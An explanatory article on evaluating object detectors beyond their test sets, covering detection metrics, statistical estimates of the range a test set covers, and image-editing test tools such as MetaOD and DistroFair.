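# Testing object detectors outside the range of their test data

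## What an object detector's test set covers and what it leaves out

An object detector is a computer-vision model that takes an image and returns a list of boxes, each with a class ("person", "bicycle") and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Detectors find pedestrians for driver-assistance systems, vehicles in drone footage and insects in field video. Developers usually evaluate a detector on a test set, a fixed collection of images in which annotators have marked the correct boxes, and publish the result as a single number.

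A test set contains only certain numbers, orientations, sizes and classes of objects, and a detector in use will be given images with others. Out-of-range testing means identifying the range a test set covers, producing images outside that range, and checking how the detector performs on them. Researchers disagree about how to choose those images and whether the resulting errors would ever occur in practice.

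### Scoring a detector's output

Scoring a detector starts with deciding whether each predicted box is close enough to the annotator's box. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. If a pedestrian's true box is 100 pixels wide and 200 tall, and the predicted box is the same size but 20 pixels too far to the right, the boxes share 80 × 200 = 16,000 pixels and together cover 24,000, so the IoU is 0.67. *Designing Object Detection Models for TinyML* (2025) explains that the older benchmark PASCAL VOC accepts any IoU above 0.5. The pedestrian's box passes that test but would fail at a stricter threshold of 0.75.

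A box that passes and has the right class is a true positive. A box with no matching object is a false positive, and an object with no matching box is a false negative. *A Robust Deep Learning Framework for Prominence Detection through Composite Feature Representations* (2026) points out that nobody labels the parts of an image where there is nothing to find, so there are no true negatives to count. Plain accuracy therefore means little for a detector. Developers instead use precision, the share of returned boxes that are correct, and recall, the share of real objects the detector found.

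Both depend on how much confidence one demands before counting a box. Suppose a tiny test set contains four people, and the detector returns five "person" boxes. Going down the list from the most confident:

| Confidence | Correct? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | yes | 1/1 = 1.00 | 1/4 |
| 0.90 | yes | 2/2 = 1.00 | 2/4 |
| 0.70 | no | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/4 |
| 0.60 | yes | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/4 |
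| 0.30 | no | 3/5 = 0.60 | 3/4 |

Average precision (AP) is the area under the precision-recall curve. By convention, the precision plotted at each level of recall is the highest reached at that level or any higher one, which smooths out the dip at the third box. Here precision is 1.00 over the first half of the recall range, 0.75 over the next quarter and zero over the last quarter, because the detector never finds the fourth person. AP is therefore 0.5 × 1.00 + 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.69.

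Averaging over all classes gives the mean average precision, or mAP. COCO, the benchmark that most detector papers now use, also averages over ten IoU thresholds, from 0.50 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) describes this scheme in full. The shifted pedestrian box counts as correct at four of the ten thresholds. Papers often call the final figure AP and report it on a scale of 0 to 100.

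In the toy example, the missed fourth person is easy to notice because a quarter of the recall range scores zero. In a test set with thousands of people, the score averages over so much that a detector could miss every person of some uncommon kind and lose only a point or two.

### Scores split by object size

COCO offers a partial remedy. It supplies separate AP figures for small objects (area under 32 × 32 pixels), medium ones (up to 96 × 96) and large ones. *GTR* (2026), which introduces a detector family of that name, gives this split for its own models and reprints it for two other recent families, RF-DETR and the one that *Ultralytics YOLO26* (2026) describes:

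| Detector | Overall AP | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTR-L | 58.9 | 42.4 | 64.0 | 76.0 |
| RF-DETR-L | 56.5 | 39.0 | 61.0 | 73.9 |
| YOLO26-L | 54.3 | 37.8 | 58.6 | 70.3 |

The best and worst overall scores in the table differ by 4.6 points, while GTR-L's scores on large and small objects differ by 33.6. Part of that larger gap arises because the same position error lowers IoU more for a small box. A five-pixel shift leaves a 100 × 200 box with an IoU of 0.90 but reduces a 10 × 20 box to 0.33. A low score on small objects may therefore reflect slightly misplaced boxes as well as missed objects.

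Improvements are just as uneven. When the GTR researchers doubled the input resolution of their smallest model from 640 to 1,280 pixels a side, overall AP rose from 53.6 to 57.0. AP on small objects rose by 6.0 points, while AP on large objects fell by 0.2. *Small-Pollinator Detection in Cluttered Field Video* (2026) combined a detector run on whole frames with one run on slices of them. AP on small objects rose from 0.367 to 0.405, but overall mAP rose by only 0.002. The paper's best model scored 0.498 on moths and 0.154 on hoverflies.

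The detector with the best overall score can even be a poor choice for a buyer who cares about distant pedestrians, who appear as small objects in the image. For *PMMA*, Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau (2026) filmed volunteers with wheelchairs, canes and walkers in a Montréal car park and trained seven older detectors on the footage. YOLOX, from 2021, had the highest overall score, 49.5, but scored only 14.8 on small objects. CenterNet, from 2019, scored 44.4 overall and 46.9 on small objects. DETR, from 2020, scored 30.4 overall and 0.0 on small objects. The test frames came from only two video clips, so these small-object scores may rest on a few people filmed many times.

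Three size bins can also be too coarse. Most drones in thermal footage fall into COCO's "small" bin, so *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026) divides it into three, the smallest of which covers objects under 8 × 8 pixels.

### Rare values and absent values

Scene factors are measurable properties of what an image contains. The four factors are object size, count (the number of objects), orientation (the angle at which an object appears, such as a cyclist upright or lying on the road) and class. A factor's observed range is the set of values it takes in a given test set.

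A value inside that range may still be rare in the test set, and a score based on few images is unreliable. In *Robust Onion*, Pathak, Karuppasamy and colleagues (2026) tested open-vocabulary detectors, which are built on vision-language models and look for whatever classes a text prompt names. They pixelated COCO images and measured what share of its original score each detector kept. With one object in the image, nearly all the detectors kept most of their score. The share began to fall above three objects and levelled off at around ten. Above 25 objects it fluctuates, probably because so few COCO images are that crowded, so the scores there shouldn't be relied on.

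When a test set has no examples of a condition, the detector gets no score for that condition, and the results table doesn't show the gap. The omission can also raise the overall score. Pathak and colleagues ran the same detectors on ODinW-13, which combines thirteen smaller datasets. About half of its images contain a single object, compared with about 12% in COCO, and only about 10% of its objects are very small, compared with about 42% in COCO. Under heavy pixelation, the detectors kept roughly 0.6 of their score on ODinW-13, nearly twice the fraction they kept on COCO. Pathak and colleagues attribute this to the large, isolated objects in ODinW-13. That is plausible, but the two collections also differ in their classes and settings, so the comparison does not isolate the effects of object count and size.

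Benchmark designers have long known that object counts differ between datasets. *Microsoft COCO* (2014) reports an average of 7.7 objects and 3.5 categories per image for its own dataset, against fewer than three objects and fewer than two categories for PASCAL VOC. These averages do not show which counts are missing, since a dataset with a mean of three objects per image may or may not include a few images with thirty.

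A test set can also leave out a class because its labels are too coarse. Liu and colleagues observe that the widely used driving datasets KITTI, Waymo and Cityscapes do not separate people who use mobility aids from other pedestrians. Wheelchair users may well appear in those images, but if they are labeled only as "pedestrian", no one can compute how often a detector misses them. Adding more images with the same labels would not help.

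### A street test set with 300 images

Suppose a team wants to run a detector on a street camera and has 300 labelled photographs to test it with. Every photograph shows between one and four people, and only six show four. The team can compute a score for those six, but should treat it with caution because it is based on only 24 people. The team can't compute a score for scenes with five or more people, because no photograph shows that many.

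None of the 300 test photographs contains five or more people, so we can't tell from them how the detector would handle a school class crossing the road. It may work well, or it may merge neighbouring children into one box or miss the traffic light beside them. The photographs also don't establish that crowds are too rare to matter. If one street scene in a hundred held five or more people, a random sample of 300 would still include no such scenes about one time in twenty.

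The team might start with coverage, the share of an agreed list of cases that the test set contains. If the list runs from one to ten people, the photographs cover four of the ten values, or 40%. If the list stops at five people, the same photographs cover 80%. The usefulness of a coverage figure therefore depends on the list, and the figure doesn't measure whether the detector gets the covered cases right. Lists of combinations are harder to cover. Ten counts and three object sizes make 30 combinations, and a test set can contain all three sizes without showing four people who are all far away.

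Next the team makes pictures of crowds by pasting eight more people into a photograph of four. It then needs an oracle, a rule for deciding whether the detector's output on the new image is an error. This is easy with labels, because the team knows where it put the extra people and can compare boxes as before. With a metamorphic oracle, the team needs no labels and instead compares the detector's output before and after the edit. If the detector found a traffic light in the original but misses it in the crowded version, and no pasted figure covers it, that counts as an error. This comparison can't reveal a traffic light that the detector misses in both versions. *Distribution-aware Fairness Test Generation* (Rajan, Soremekun and colleagues, 2023) uses both kinds of oracle in DistroFair, a tool that tests image-recognition services rather than box detectors.

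The last requirement is validity, which means that the image should show a scene that could occur and that the detector ought to handle. Twelve people on a zebra crossing are a valid test, but failing to detect twelve people hovering above the rooftops would not be a fault. An unlikely scene can still be valid, such as a person lying in the road, whom a driver-assistance system must not miss. Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, note that a tool for raising coverage may propose sun, snow and a rainbow in one image, and that engineers have to filter such proposals by how likely they are in real life. Engineers may disagree about which proposals are likely enough to keep.

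### Whether the failures are more numerous, and whether they are real

Sahu and Carlan, whose case studies concern stop-sign recognition and railway-track segmentation, call a test dataset good if it exercises the system with problematic inputs, which they expect to lower measured performance. A drop alone is weak evidence for out-of-range testing, because pasting a person into a photograph may cause errors however many people were already there. A more useful test compares the results with those from in-range images, which the team edits or generates in the same way but keeps within the observed range of counts, orientations, sizes and classes. If adding a third person, which stays in range, causes as many errors as adding a fifth, which does not, then leaving the range has revealed no more failures. The field is divided on whether out-of-range tests find more failures than in-range tests.

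The other question is whether those failures recur in real images. Every edit can leave an artefact, such as a hard seam, a shadow falling the wrong way, or a pattern in the pixels that no human would notice. A detector that misses the traffic light in a collage of twelve people may find it in a photograph of twelve people. Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026) report in *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* that detectors often perform worse when weather, surroundings or the look of objects change. They value synthetic images for probing detectors because an experimenter can control what changes. They also describe a gap between synthetic and real images, which appears when a model trained on synthetic images performs worse on real ones. Testing raises the reverse concern, that a detector trained on real photographs may fail on a synthetic image merely because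 it is synthetic. Benchmarks of real photographs taken under changed conditions are one way to check.

A method could find many failures but few real ones, and much of the disagreement over which tests to generate comes from how people weigh the number of failures against whether they are real. Rajan and colleagues edit real photographs until a count or an orientation falls outside the observed range, hypothesizing that developers have already checked the likely scenes and neglected the unlikely ones. Others build whole scenes with a simulator or an image generator, so that the tester can choose each object's pose, size and type. Safety engineers tend to start from a written description of the operating domain, the conditions in which the system is specified to work, and look for tests that fill the parts missing from the test set. A fourth view, opposed to these three, is that testers should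 stay within the distribution that a generative model has learned from existing data and look for rare combinations there. Dola's *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Deep Generative Models* develops this approach.

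## Estimating the range of counts, orientations, sizes and classes

The busiest of the team's 300 street photographs shows four people. A picture with five may be out of range, depending on how the team counted. How well the team can judge whether such a picture would be rare in use depends on how many photographs it has and where it took them.

### Counts and sizes

To find the range of counts, the team counts the objects of each class in every photograph and keeps the smallest and largest number for each class. It counts classes separately because a photograph of four people and one of four parked cars have the same total. For most classes the minimum is zero, so only the maximum excludes anything. Most of the classes that Rajan and colleagues edited in DistroFair had a minimum of zero, so deleting every object of a class often left the image inside the range. The range can also include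 counts that the team has never tested. If the photographs show one, two or four bicycles but never three, three is still inside the range. The team can avoid this by recording every count that occurs instead of only the smallest and largest.

COCO's size bins use pixels in the original image, but an object's share of the image, or its size in pixels after resizing, is a better guide to what the detector has to work with. An object of 32 × 32 pixels fills 0.33% of a 640 × 480 image but only 0.05% of a 1920 × 1080 one. Many detectors also resize every input to a fixed size. If a detector reduces the larger image to a width of 640 pixels, the object ends up about 11 pixels wide.

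*Training-Free Metrics for Synthetic Object Detection Data* (Nam, Yeo and Kim, 2026) measures box size as a share of image area, with bin boundaries at 0.1%, 0.5% and 2%. It then averages over all the boxes in an image, which suits ranking training sets but not estimating the range of sizes. A bus that fills 20% of the image and a pedestrian who fills 0.02% average about 10%, so the image goes into the top bin and the pedestrian's size is lost. Recording the smallest and largest box of each class in each image keeps that information. The smallest boxes are worth checking by eye, since some will be large objects cut off by the edge of the image.

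### Orientation and class

Orientation can mean an object's rotation within the image, which is a single angle, or its viewpoint, the direction from which the camera sees it in three dimensions. A cyclist lying in the road is rotated within the image, while a cyclist riding away from the camera instead of across its view is still upright but seen from a different viewpoint.

The usual label is an upright box, with sides parallel to the edges of the image, which records neither the object's rotation nor the viewpoint. If a flat rectangle of width w and height h turns by an angle θ, its upright box has width w|cos θ| + h|sin θ| and height w|sin θ| + h|cos θ|. A plank of 20 × 100 pixels turned by 30° in either direction has a box of about 67 × 97, the same as an unturned door of that size. Viewpoint is even harder to recover, because a car can have identical boxes from the front and from behind.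 For people, the shape of the box gives a hint about orientation, because a standing person is usually taller than wide, but a wide box may also contain a standing person with outstretched arms.

The team needs more detailed labels to measure angles. Rotated boxes or object outlines give the direction of an object's long axis, but not which end is the front. Measuring viewpoint requires three-dimensional boxes or a person to label each object "front", "side" or "rear".

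A class is either present in the test data or absent from it, and you can tell which from the labels if the label list has a name for that class. Some lists put wheelchair users under "pedestrian", so their labels don't show whether the data includes any.

### Ranges from labels and ranges from a detector

Running a detector over the photographs and counting its boxes is cheaper than labelling by hand, but any detector that misses objects will shrink the estimated range. Rajan and colleagues took their ranges from detector output, and the worked examples in their paper include many missed objects. In one photograph, Microsoft's image-recognition service detected 3 of 15 cars, 2 of 7 people and 1 of 5 traffic lights. Amazon's service detected 3 of 8 cars in another photograph, and Google's detected 2 of 12 in a third.

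Suppose a detector finds at most three cars in any test image, although one photograph contains fifteen. A team that estimates the range from the detector's output will treat a new picture of five cars as out of range. If the detector fails on that picture, the team will wrongly blame an unfamiliar count. The output is just as unreliable for showing that a class is absent. Microsoft's service detected no cats in the sample, so Rajan and colleagues counted a single inserted cat as out of range for it, but the photographs may have contained cats that the service missed.

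False detections push the maximum up instead, but they probably don't cancel out missed detections at the top of the range. In a crowd, people hide one another and a detector tends to miss more of them, so the images that should set the maximum have the worst undercounts.

Detector output is more dependable for proportions. Nam and colleagues replaced the hand labels of their real reference images with boxes from two detectors, YOLOv8m and Grounding DINO, and compared how often each class occurred. The correlations with the hand labels were 0.998 and 0.992. Correlation ignores scale, so a detector that found half the objects of every class would still have a correlation of 1. These figures support using a detector to learn which classes are common, but they are not evidence that it gets the maximum counts right. A compromise that takes little labor is to sort the photographs by the detector's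 count and have a person recount the top few dozen, though this still misses a crowd that the detector overlooked almost entirely.

### Separate ranges for groups of similar images

A range of counts computed over a whole test set can include scenes that the test set doesn't cover. Suppose half the photographs show a pedestrian zone with up to 20 people and half show a motorway with no people. A scene with six people on the motorway would be inside the overall range, even though no photograph resembles it. If the team computes a separate range for each group, that scene falls outside the motorway range.

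The groups can come from records such as the camera or the hour, or from a clustering algorithm, which groups images with similar measurements (DistroFair clusters on class counts). When nobody has labelled the factors that matter, *Understanding and Testing Generalization of Deep Networks on Out-of-Distribution Data* (2021) suggests clustering on the internal features of a network trained on other images. Its experiment used image classifiers and coloured handwritten digits. It split the images of each digit into eight clusters, trained on one resulting subset and tested on the others. Accuracy fell by different amounts on different subsets, so the clusters evidently differed in something that affected the classifiers. However, the clusters had no names, and a team needs those names to know what to photograph next.

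Splitting 300 photographs into ten equal groups leaves 30 in each, and a maximum over 30 images guarantees much less than a maximum over 300.

### What the largest observed count guarantees

If the 300 photographs are independent random draws from the scenes the camera will record in use, the next image from the camera is as likely as any of them to contain the most people. Without ties, the chance that it contains more people than every earlier photograph would be exactly 1/301. Ties are common with counts, and they only make it less likely that the new image strictly exceeds the old maximum. For n photographs, the chance is therefore at most 1/(n + 1), which is 0.33% for n = 300. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) gives the general result for ranges between any two ordered observations, where ties can likewise only raise the share of cases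 that fall within the range.

A camera that saves one image a minute produces 1,440 a day. On average, at most about five of them would show more people than the busiest of the 300 photographs. With a group of 30 photographs the bound is 1/31, or up to about 46 images a day. (Within a group the argument also requires that the team formed the groups without using the counts. Otherwise a crowded new image may simply land in another group.)

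The bound of 1/301 applies to a single class. Summing it over COCO's 80 classes gives 80/301, so up to about 27% of new images could exceed the observed maximum for at least one class. The true figure will usually be lower, because the sum counts an image twice if it exceeds two maxima and because ties are frequent. Even so, for a detector with many classes, a scene that is out of range in some respect may be quite ordinary. A team that equates "out of range" with "unlikely" could dismiss tests of scenes that its camera would record every day.

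### Wilks's formula for continuous factors

The 1/(n + 1) bound is an average over all the samples the team might have drawn, and the one it did draw may be unlucky. In 1941 the American statistician Samuel Wilks published a method that accounts for this. The user picks a share of cases and a level of confidence, and the method gives the number of observations needed for the range from smallest to largest to hold at least that share with that confidence. It works for any continuous distribution, so it would suit a factor such as the height of the tallest person in each photograph that shows people.

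The reasoning is short. The n values cut the population into n + 1 slices, and by symmetry the two end slices together are, statistically, the same size as the two lowest slices together. The two lowest slices exceed a share ε of the population exactly when fewer than two of the n values fall within its lowest ε. The chance of that is

(1 − ε)^n + nε(1 − ε)^(n − 1).

For ε = 5%, this is 5.2% with 92 images and just under 5.0% with 93, so 95% confidence that the observed range contains 95% of cases requires 93 images. *Order Statistics and Probabilistic Robust Control* (2008) gives the same expression in a slightly different form and applies it to much stricter targets. *Remarks on statistical aspects of safety analysis of complex systems* gives the figure for 100 runs of a simulation.

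| Observations | Share of cases inside the range | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 93 | 95% | 95% |
| 100 | 95.3% | 95% |
| 300 | 98.4% | 95% |
| 1,483 | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| 9,230 | 99.9% | 99.9% |

The row for 300 comes from an approximation by Henry Scheffé and John Tukey, which McVittie, Lysy and Asgharian (2026), in *Sample Size Determination Under Selection Bias*, restate. It is

n ≈ (x/4) × (1 + q)/(1 − q) + (k − 1)/2,

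where q is the share of cases. For the plain range from minimum to maximum, k is 2, and x is the value that a chi-square variable with 2k degrees of freedom stays below with the chosen confidence. For 95% confidence x is 9.49, and with q = 0.95 the formula again gives 93.

When only the upper end of the range matters, the largest measurement can serve as the upper limit, as in *Probabilistic risk bounds for the characterization of radiological contamination* (2017). The chance that this limit covers less than 1 − ε of cases is (1 − ε)^n for n images. So 59 images are enough for 95% confidence that it covers at least 95% of cases, and 300 images raise that share to 99% at the same confidence.

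*Calibrated Bayesian Nonparametric Tolerance Intervals* (2026) criticises Wilks's method as conservative. The method's limits must be observed values, so its confidence often exceeds the requested level and the range is wider than necessary. This is a minor problem for a team looking for scenes beyond its range. A greater limitation is that the guarantee covers only 95% of cases, and the other 5% might include a child directly in front of the bumper.

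### Gaps between orientations

Angles have no smallest or largest value. Cars at 350° and 10° are 20° apart, but subtracting the minimum from the maximum gives 340°. It makes more sense to place the observed angles around a circle and find the widest gap.

Some wide gaps will appear by chance. Suppose every direction is equally likely and the team measures n = 50 independent angles. The average gap is 360°/50 = 7.2°, but the expected largest gap is 360° × H_n/n, where H_n is the harmonic number 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. H_50 is about 4.5, so the expected largest gap is about 32°. With 300 angles, it is still 7.5°.

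The harmonic number H_n appears because the gaps between random points on a circle, as fractions of the circle, have the same joint distribution as independent exponential lifetimes with equal means, as fractions of their sum. If n light bulbs do not age and each lasts one year on average, the first fails after an average of 1/n years, the next after a further 1/(n − 1) years, and so on, so the last fails after an average of H_n years.

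A gap of 32° among 50 angles is therefore not evidence that an orientation is missing. Any one gap among n angles exceeds a fraction x of the circle with probability (1 − x)^(n − 1), so the probability that the largest gap exceeds x is at most n(1 − x)^(n − 1). With 50 angles, a gap wider than about 47° would be surprising, because it would occur by chance in fewer than one sample in twenty.

This calculation suits cars seen from a drone better than pedestrians seen from a street camera. Nearly all pedestrians are within a few degrees of upright, so the rest of the circle is almost empty and the directions are clearly not equally likely. For pedestrians, it is more useful for the team to choose a range of angles beforehand, such as those of people lying down, and estimate how often they occur. If none of 300 random photographs shows a person lying down, the team can be 95% confident that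 fewer than 1% of scenes do.

Whether a rotation counts as out of range also depends on how precisely angles are compared. Rajan and colleagues kept the set of observed angles for each class and found that any rotation took an object outside that set. With exact angles, even a one-degree turn usually produces an angle that appears in no photograph. Some tolerance, perhaps the expected largest gap, would stop trivial rotations from counting as out of range.

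### Classes that have not appeared yet

A maximum is no use for classes, but the rare classes in a sample provide information about the unseen ones. The standard estimate, devised by I. J. Good and Alan Turing, divides the number of classes that occur in exactly one image by the number of images. The result estimates how many new classes the next image will contain on average.

The estimate comes from treating each photograph in turn as if it were the new one. Each photograph adds to the other 299 only the classes that appear in no other photograph, so the total added is the number of classes that occur in exactly one image. If 12 classes in the street set each appear in a single photograph, the estimate is 12/300 = 0.04 new classes per image, so at most about four new images in a hundred would show a class that the set lacks.

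The calculation doesn't identify the missing classes. It also fails if annotators work from a fixed list, because objects not on the list are never counted. Someone has to record every kind of object in the photographs, including kinds the detector has no class for. If no class occurs exactly once, the estimate is zero, but a small sample may still be missing classes.

### Extrapolating beyond the largest value

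None of these methods gives the chance of a count far above the observed maximum. The 300 photographs bound how often more than four people will appear, but the bound is the same whether there are five people or 44. Extreme-value methods are meant to distinguish these cases by fitting a curve to the highest observed counts and extending it.

A common version models how far values exceed a high threshold u. Among values above u, the chance of exceeding u by more than y is (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ), where σ sets the scale and ξ the shape of the tail. A positive ξ means a heavy tail, zero means an exponential tail, and a negative ξ means a hard upper limit.

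Suppose a second team has 300 photographs of a busier square. Fifteen of them (5%) show more than ten people, and the fit gives σ = 4. The chance of an image with more than 30 people then depends heavily on ξ:

| ξ | Chance of more than 30 people |
|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0 |
| 0 | about 1 in 3,000 |
| 0.3 | about 1 in 420 |

Fifteen observations are too few to distinguish these cases, because the standard error of ξ would be about 0.26 when its true value is zero. The method also assumes that the process behind moderately busy scenes also produces very busy ones. A football match breaks that assumption, since the size of the crowd leaving the stadium has little to do with how many shoppers cross on an ordinary day. The counts in the original street set run only from one to four, which is too few distinct values to fit a tail. Knowing how many people fit on the crossing would help more than a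 fitted curve.

### When the photographs are not a random sample

All these calculations treat the image as the unit because objects in one image are not independent. Thirty cars parked along one kerb all point the same way, and counting them as 30 independent angles would make the coverage of orientations look far better than it is. Images can also depend on one another. If the 300 photographs are frames from ten short video clips, and the frames within each clip are almost identical, they carry about as much information as ten images. The bound on the probability of exceeding the maximum then rises from 0.33% to 1/11, or 9%.

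A minimum and a maximum also depend on very few images, so one mistake can change them. An annotator who labels the faces on an advertising poster as people could raise the maximum from four to forty. The team can guard against such mistakes by using the second-lowest and second-highest values instead. In the Scheffé–Tukey formula, k then becomes 4, and the number of images needed rises from 93 to 153. Checking and correcting the labels of the few most extreme photographs takes less work, but it catches only objects that annotators added by mistake. If they skipped half of a crowd, the count may not be extreme enough for the team to check that photograph.

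The estimated range fails most seriously when the photographs do not represent deployment. McVittie and colleagues measured this effect in simulations with medical survival times. They used the standard formula to choose a sample size at which the range should hold 80% of a population with 95% confidence, then drew 1,000 samples in which long survival times were over-represented. In almost every setting, the range held 80% of the population in far fewer than 95% of the samples. They derived corrected formulas, one of which came close to 95% throughout, but the correction requires knowing how the biased distribution relates to the true one, which the original formula does not.

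Video produces the same bias as the survival data. In frames taken at random moments, a pedestrian who needs 20 seconds to cross appears twice as often as one who needs ten. This is harmless if the team wants to know about future frames. But the sample overstates the share of passers-by who use a walking frame, because they tend to cross more slowly. The team can correct that figure because it knows how the bias arises.

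Usually nobody knows the range of counts, orientations, sizes and classes that a detector will meet in deployment. Rajan and colleagues drew 300 images at random from the COCO photographs that contain traffic lights, and took 315 Cityscapes images from a single city, Bremen. This restriction was reasonable because it kept their tool from pasting a car into a picture of the sky, but the resulting ranges describe those two selections and not any particular deployment. A larger sample from Bremen would reduce the uncertainty about Bremen, but the ranges might not hold for a camera in Mumbai. Sahu and Carlan point out that ISO 21448:2022, a safety standard for road vehicles, requires datasets to approximate the real world well but offers no practical guidance on how to collect them.

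### Comparing two sets of images

A team can collect images from the real camera and compare them with the test set, but the usual measures for comparing image sets are poor at this. The best known, the Fréchet inception distance (FID), compares the mean and spread of features that a neural network computes from each set. Nam and colleagues ranked 20 sets of drone images by their closeness to a reference set. One came from the same footage as the reference, but they had narrowed it so that a single class, sequence or size range dominated. Under FID, its average rank was 6.5, while the best set from other footage with an ordinary mix of contents averaged 12.5. A team that relied on FID could therefore get a good score for a narrow test set.

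Nam and colleagues' own measure, Conditional-Composition Domain Match (CCDM), sorts images into 12 groups by object count (up to one, two to five, six or more) and four bins of average box size. A finer version also splits them by the most common class. CCDM compares appearance within each group, then adds a penalty for differences in the share of images per group. In one experiment, they kept the images fixed and deleted the labels of the rarest classes until 10 of the 80 classes remained. The mAP of a detector trained on those labels fell from 0.325 to 0.031. FID did not change because the images were the same, while CCDM rose from 0.0113 to 0.0158.

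CCDM therefore responds to changes in count, size and class mix, but it is a weak tool for finding missing ranges. Nam and colleagues built it to choose training sets, and they assume that the reference images represent deployment. The top count bin has no upper limit, so images of six people and sixty people go into the same group. The appearance comparison skips any group with fewer than four images in either set, including every group that the test set lacks. The penalty for a different mix is multiplied by the overall difference in appearance, so it shrinks towards zero when the two sets look alike.

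The penalty could be used without that multiplication. It is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 for identical proportions to 1 (in bits) for sets with no group in common. But it measures how much the proportions differ, and an empty group may account for very little of that. Using only the three count bins, compare these invented cases:

| | Up to 1 object | 2 to 5 | 6 or more | Divergence |
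|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test set A | 40% | 60% | 0% | |
| Deployment A | 40% | 55% | 5% | 0.026 |
| Test set B | 30% | 65% | 5% | |
| Deployment B | 50% | 45% | 5% | 0.031 |

Test set A has no crowded images, yet its divergence is lower than that of test set B, which has every kind. The team learns more from the percentages themselves, which show the zero. It should also use coarse bins when it has few images. In an experiment by Nam and colleagues with 250 images per candidate set, 12 groups covered 97.5% of the reference set, while a finer version with 351 groups covered only 40.6%. Most empty groups in the finer version would be empty because the sample was small, so a team that tried to fill them would be responding mostly to sampling noise.

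## Editing real images until they leave the observed range

The street team's 300 photographs show one to four people, and the quickest way to get a picture of five is to paste someone into a picture of four. Developers have already checked the scenes they expect and fixed many of the errors they found, so another thousand ordinary scenes will mostly turn up errors they know about. Scenes that nobody has checked, such as these edited ones, should reveal more new errors.

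Starting from a real photograph also makes errors easier to interpret. If an error appears only after the edit, the developer knows what changed and can compare the two pictures. Editing also takes little time and hardware. DistroFair took about 7.7 seconds per image on a rented machine with a single GPU. Rajan and colleagues point out that recreating a rare driving scene on a real road, by contrast, may be slow or dangerous.

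### Pasting objects without measuring a range

Shuai Wang and Zhendong Su developed an early tool of this kind, MetaOD, in 2019. *Metamorphic Object Insertion for Testing Object Detection Systems* (2020) describes how MetaOD extracts objects from images, selects which to use, and inserts them into a background photograph to make a natural-looking picture.

MetaOD uses a metamorphic oracle: it ignores the detector's result for the inserted object and requires the remaining results to match those from the original photograph. Suppose a detector finds two people, a car and a traffic light, and MetaOD adds a dog. The detector should still find the two people, the car and the light, whether it labels the dog correctly, labels it a sheep or misses it. If the detector misses the light or detects a bicycle that isn't there, MetaOD reports a failure.

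Wang and Su tried this on four commercial detection services and four pretrained models from TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library. They found tens of thousands of failures, but that total is hard to interpret because a tool that can generate images indefinitely will find more failures the longer it runs. They also retrained a model on the images that had caused errors, and its mAP rose from 9.3 to 10.5. This suggests that the images were useful for training, but 9.3 is a very low score, and a weak model may gain from almost any extra training data.

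MetaOD does not measure the range of a test set. Adding a dog to a photograph of two people may produce an ordinary scene, so the failures MetaOD finds are evidence that inserting objects causes detection errors, whether or not the edited image falls outside that range.

When a detector fails on a synthetic image that looks unreal to a person, the failure may not be evidence of a weakness in the detector. *Testing Object Detection for Autonomous Driving Systems via 3D Reconstruction* (2021) raises this objection and proposes building three-dimensional models of vehicles from real photographs and adding them to empty parts of a scene. The method works out the perspective from the vanishing point, where parallel lines such as lane markings appear to meet.

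### How DistroFair decides what is out of range

DistroFair (Rajan et al., 2023, revised 2024) adds the measurement that MetaOD lacks. It tests what the paper calls class-level fairness by looking for classes of object that a recognition service handles worse than others.

In the experiments, Detectron2, an open-source detection library from Meta, located the objects in each photograph. The k-means algorithm then sorted the photographs into clusters with similar contents. K-means starts with a chosen number of centres, assigns each photograph to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its photographs, and repeats until the groups stop changing. It would probably group a photograph of three people and a car with one of four people and a car, rather than with one of twelve cars. Rajan and colleagues chose k-means because it handles large datasets, always converges, and adapts to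 clusters of different shapes and sizes. The last reason is doubtful, since k-means tends to produce compact groups of similar extent and may split a broad cluster in two.

For each class c in a cluster, DistroFair records three things: the smallest count, min_c, the largest count, max_c, and the set of angles at which objects of that class appear, Θ_c. An edited image is out of range for class c if

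- it contains fewer than min_c or more than max_c objects of that class, or
- an object of that class has an angle that is not in Θ_c.

The paper is slightly inconsistent about where the counts come from. The published algorithm takes min_c and max_c from the service under test, but in the description of the experiments, Detectron2 finds the objects. If the counts come from the service, each service has its own range.

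DistroFair then tries to make one edited image for each photograph and each selected class. To save time, Rajan and colleagues deleted and rotated only people, cars, motorcycles and trucks. They inserted those four classes plus birds, cats and dogs, which they considered common in road scenes.

The number of objects to insert depends on the observed range. If the photographs in a cluster show one to four people, a photograph with three needs at least two more people to exceed the maximum. In general, a photograph with n objects of a class needs at least max_c − n + 1 more, where max_c is the largest number of objects of that class in any photograph in the cluster.

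| People in the photograph | Most people an in-range edit can add | Fewest people an out-of-range edit must add |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 |

An out-of-range edit therefore pastes more people into a photograph than any in-range edit of the same photograph. If the detector makes more errors on out-of-range images, the cause may be the larger crowd or the extra pasting. The team could separate the two by comparing different photographs that had the same number of people added. For example, adding two people keeps a photograph of two in range but takes a photograph of three out of range.

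### Making the edits look plausible

A pasted person should be the right size for the spot where they stand. DistroFair uses a table of heights relative to a car's, which Rajan and colleagues worked out once by experiment. It also segments each photograph, assigning every pixel to a class and separating individual people and cars.

Suppose that, in the table, a person is 1.2 times as tall as a car. In the photograph, a person whose feet are at row 300, counting down from the top, is 60 pixels tall, so a car in the same place would be 50 pixels tall. A real car nearer the camera, at row 400, is 90 pixels tall. A car's height therefore grows by 40 pixels over 100 rows. At row 350, a car would be 70 pixels tall, so a pasted person should be 1.2 × 70 = 84 pixels tall.

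This straight-line rule is exact for a level camera above flat ground, because an object's height in pixels and the distance of its base below the horizon shrink in the same proportion as it moves away. The rule fails on a hill, and its accuracy depends on the reference objects. If the person at row 300 is a child 40 pixels tall, the same calculation makes the pasted adult 74 pixels tall instead of 84.

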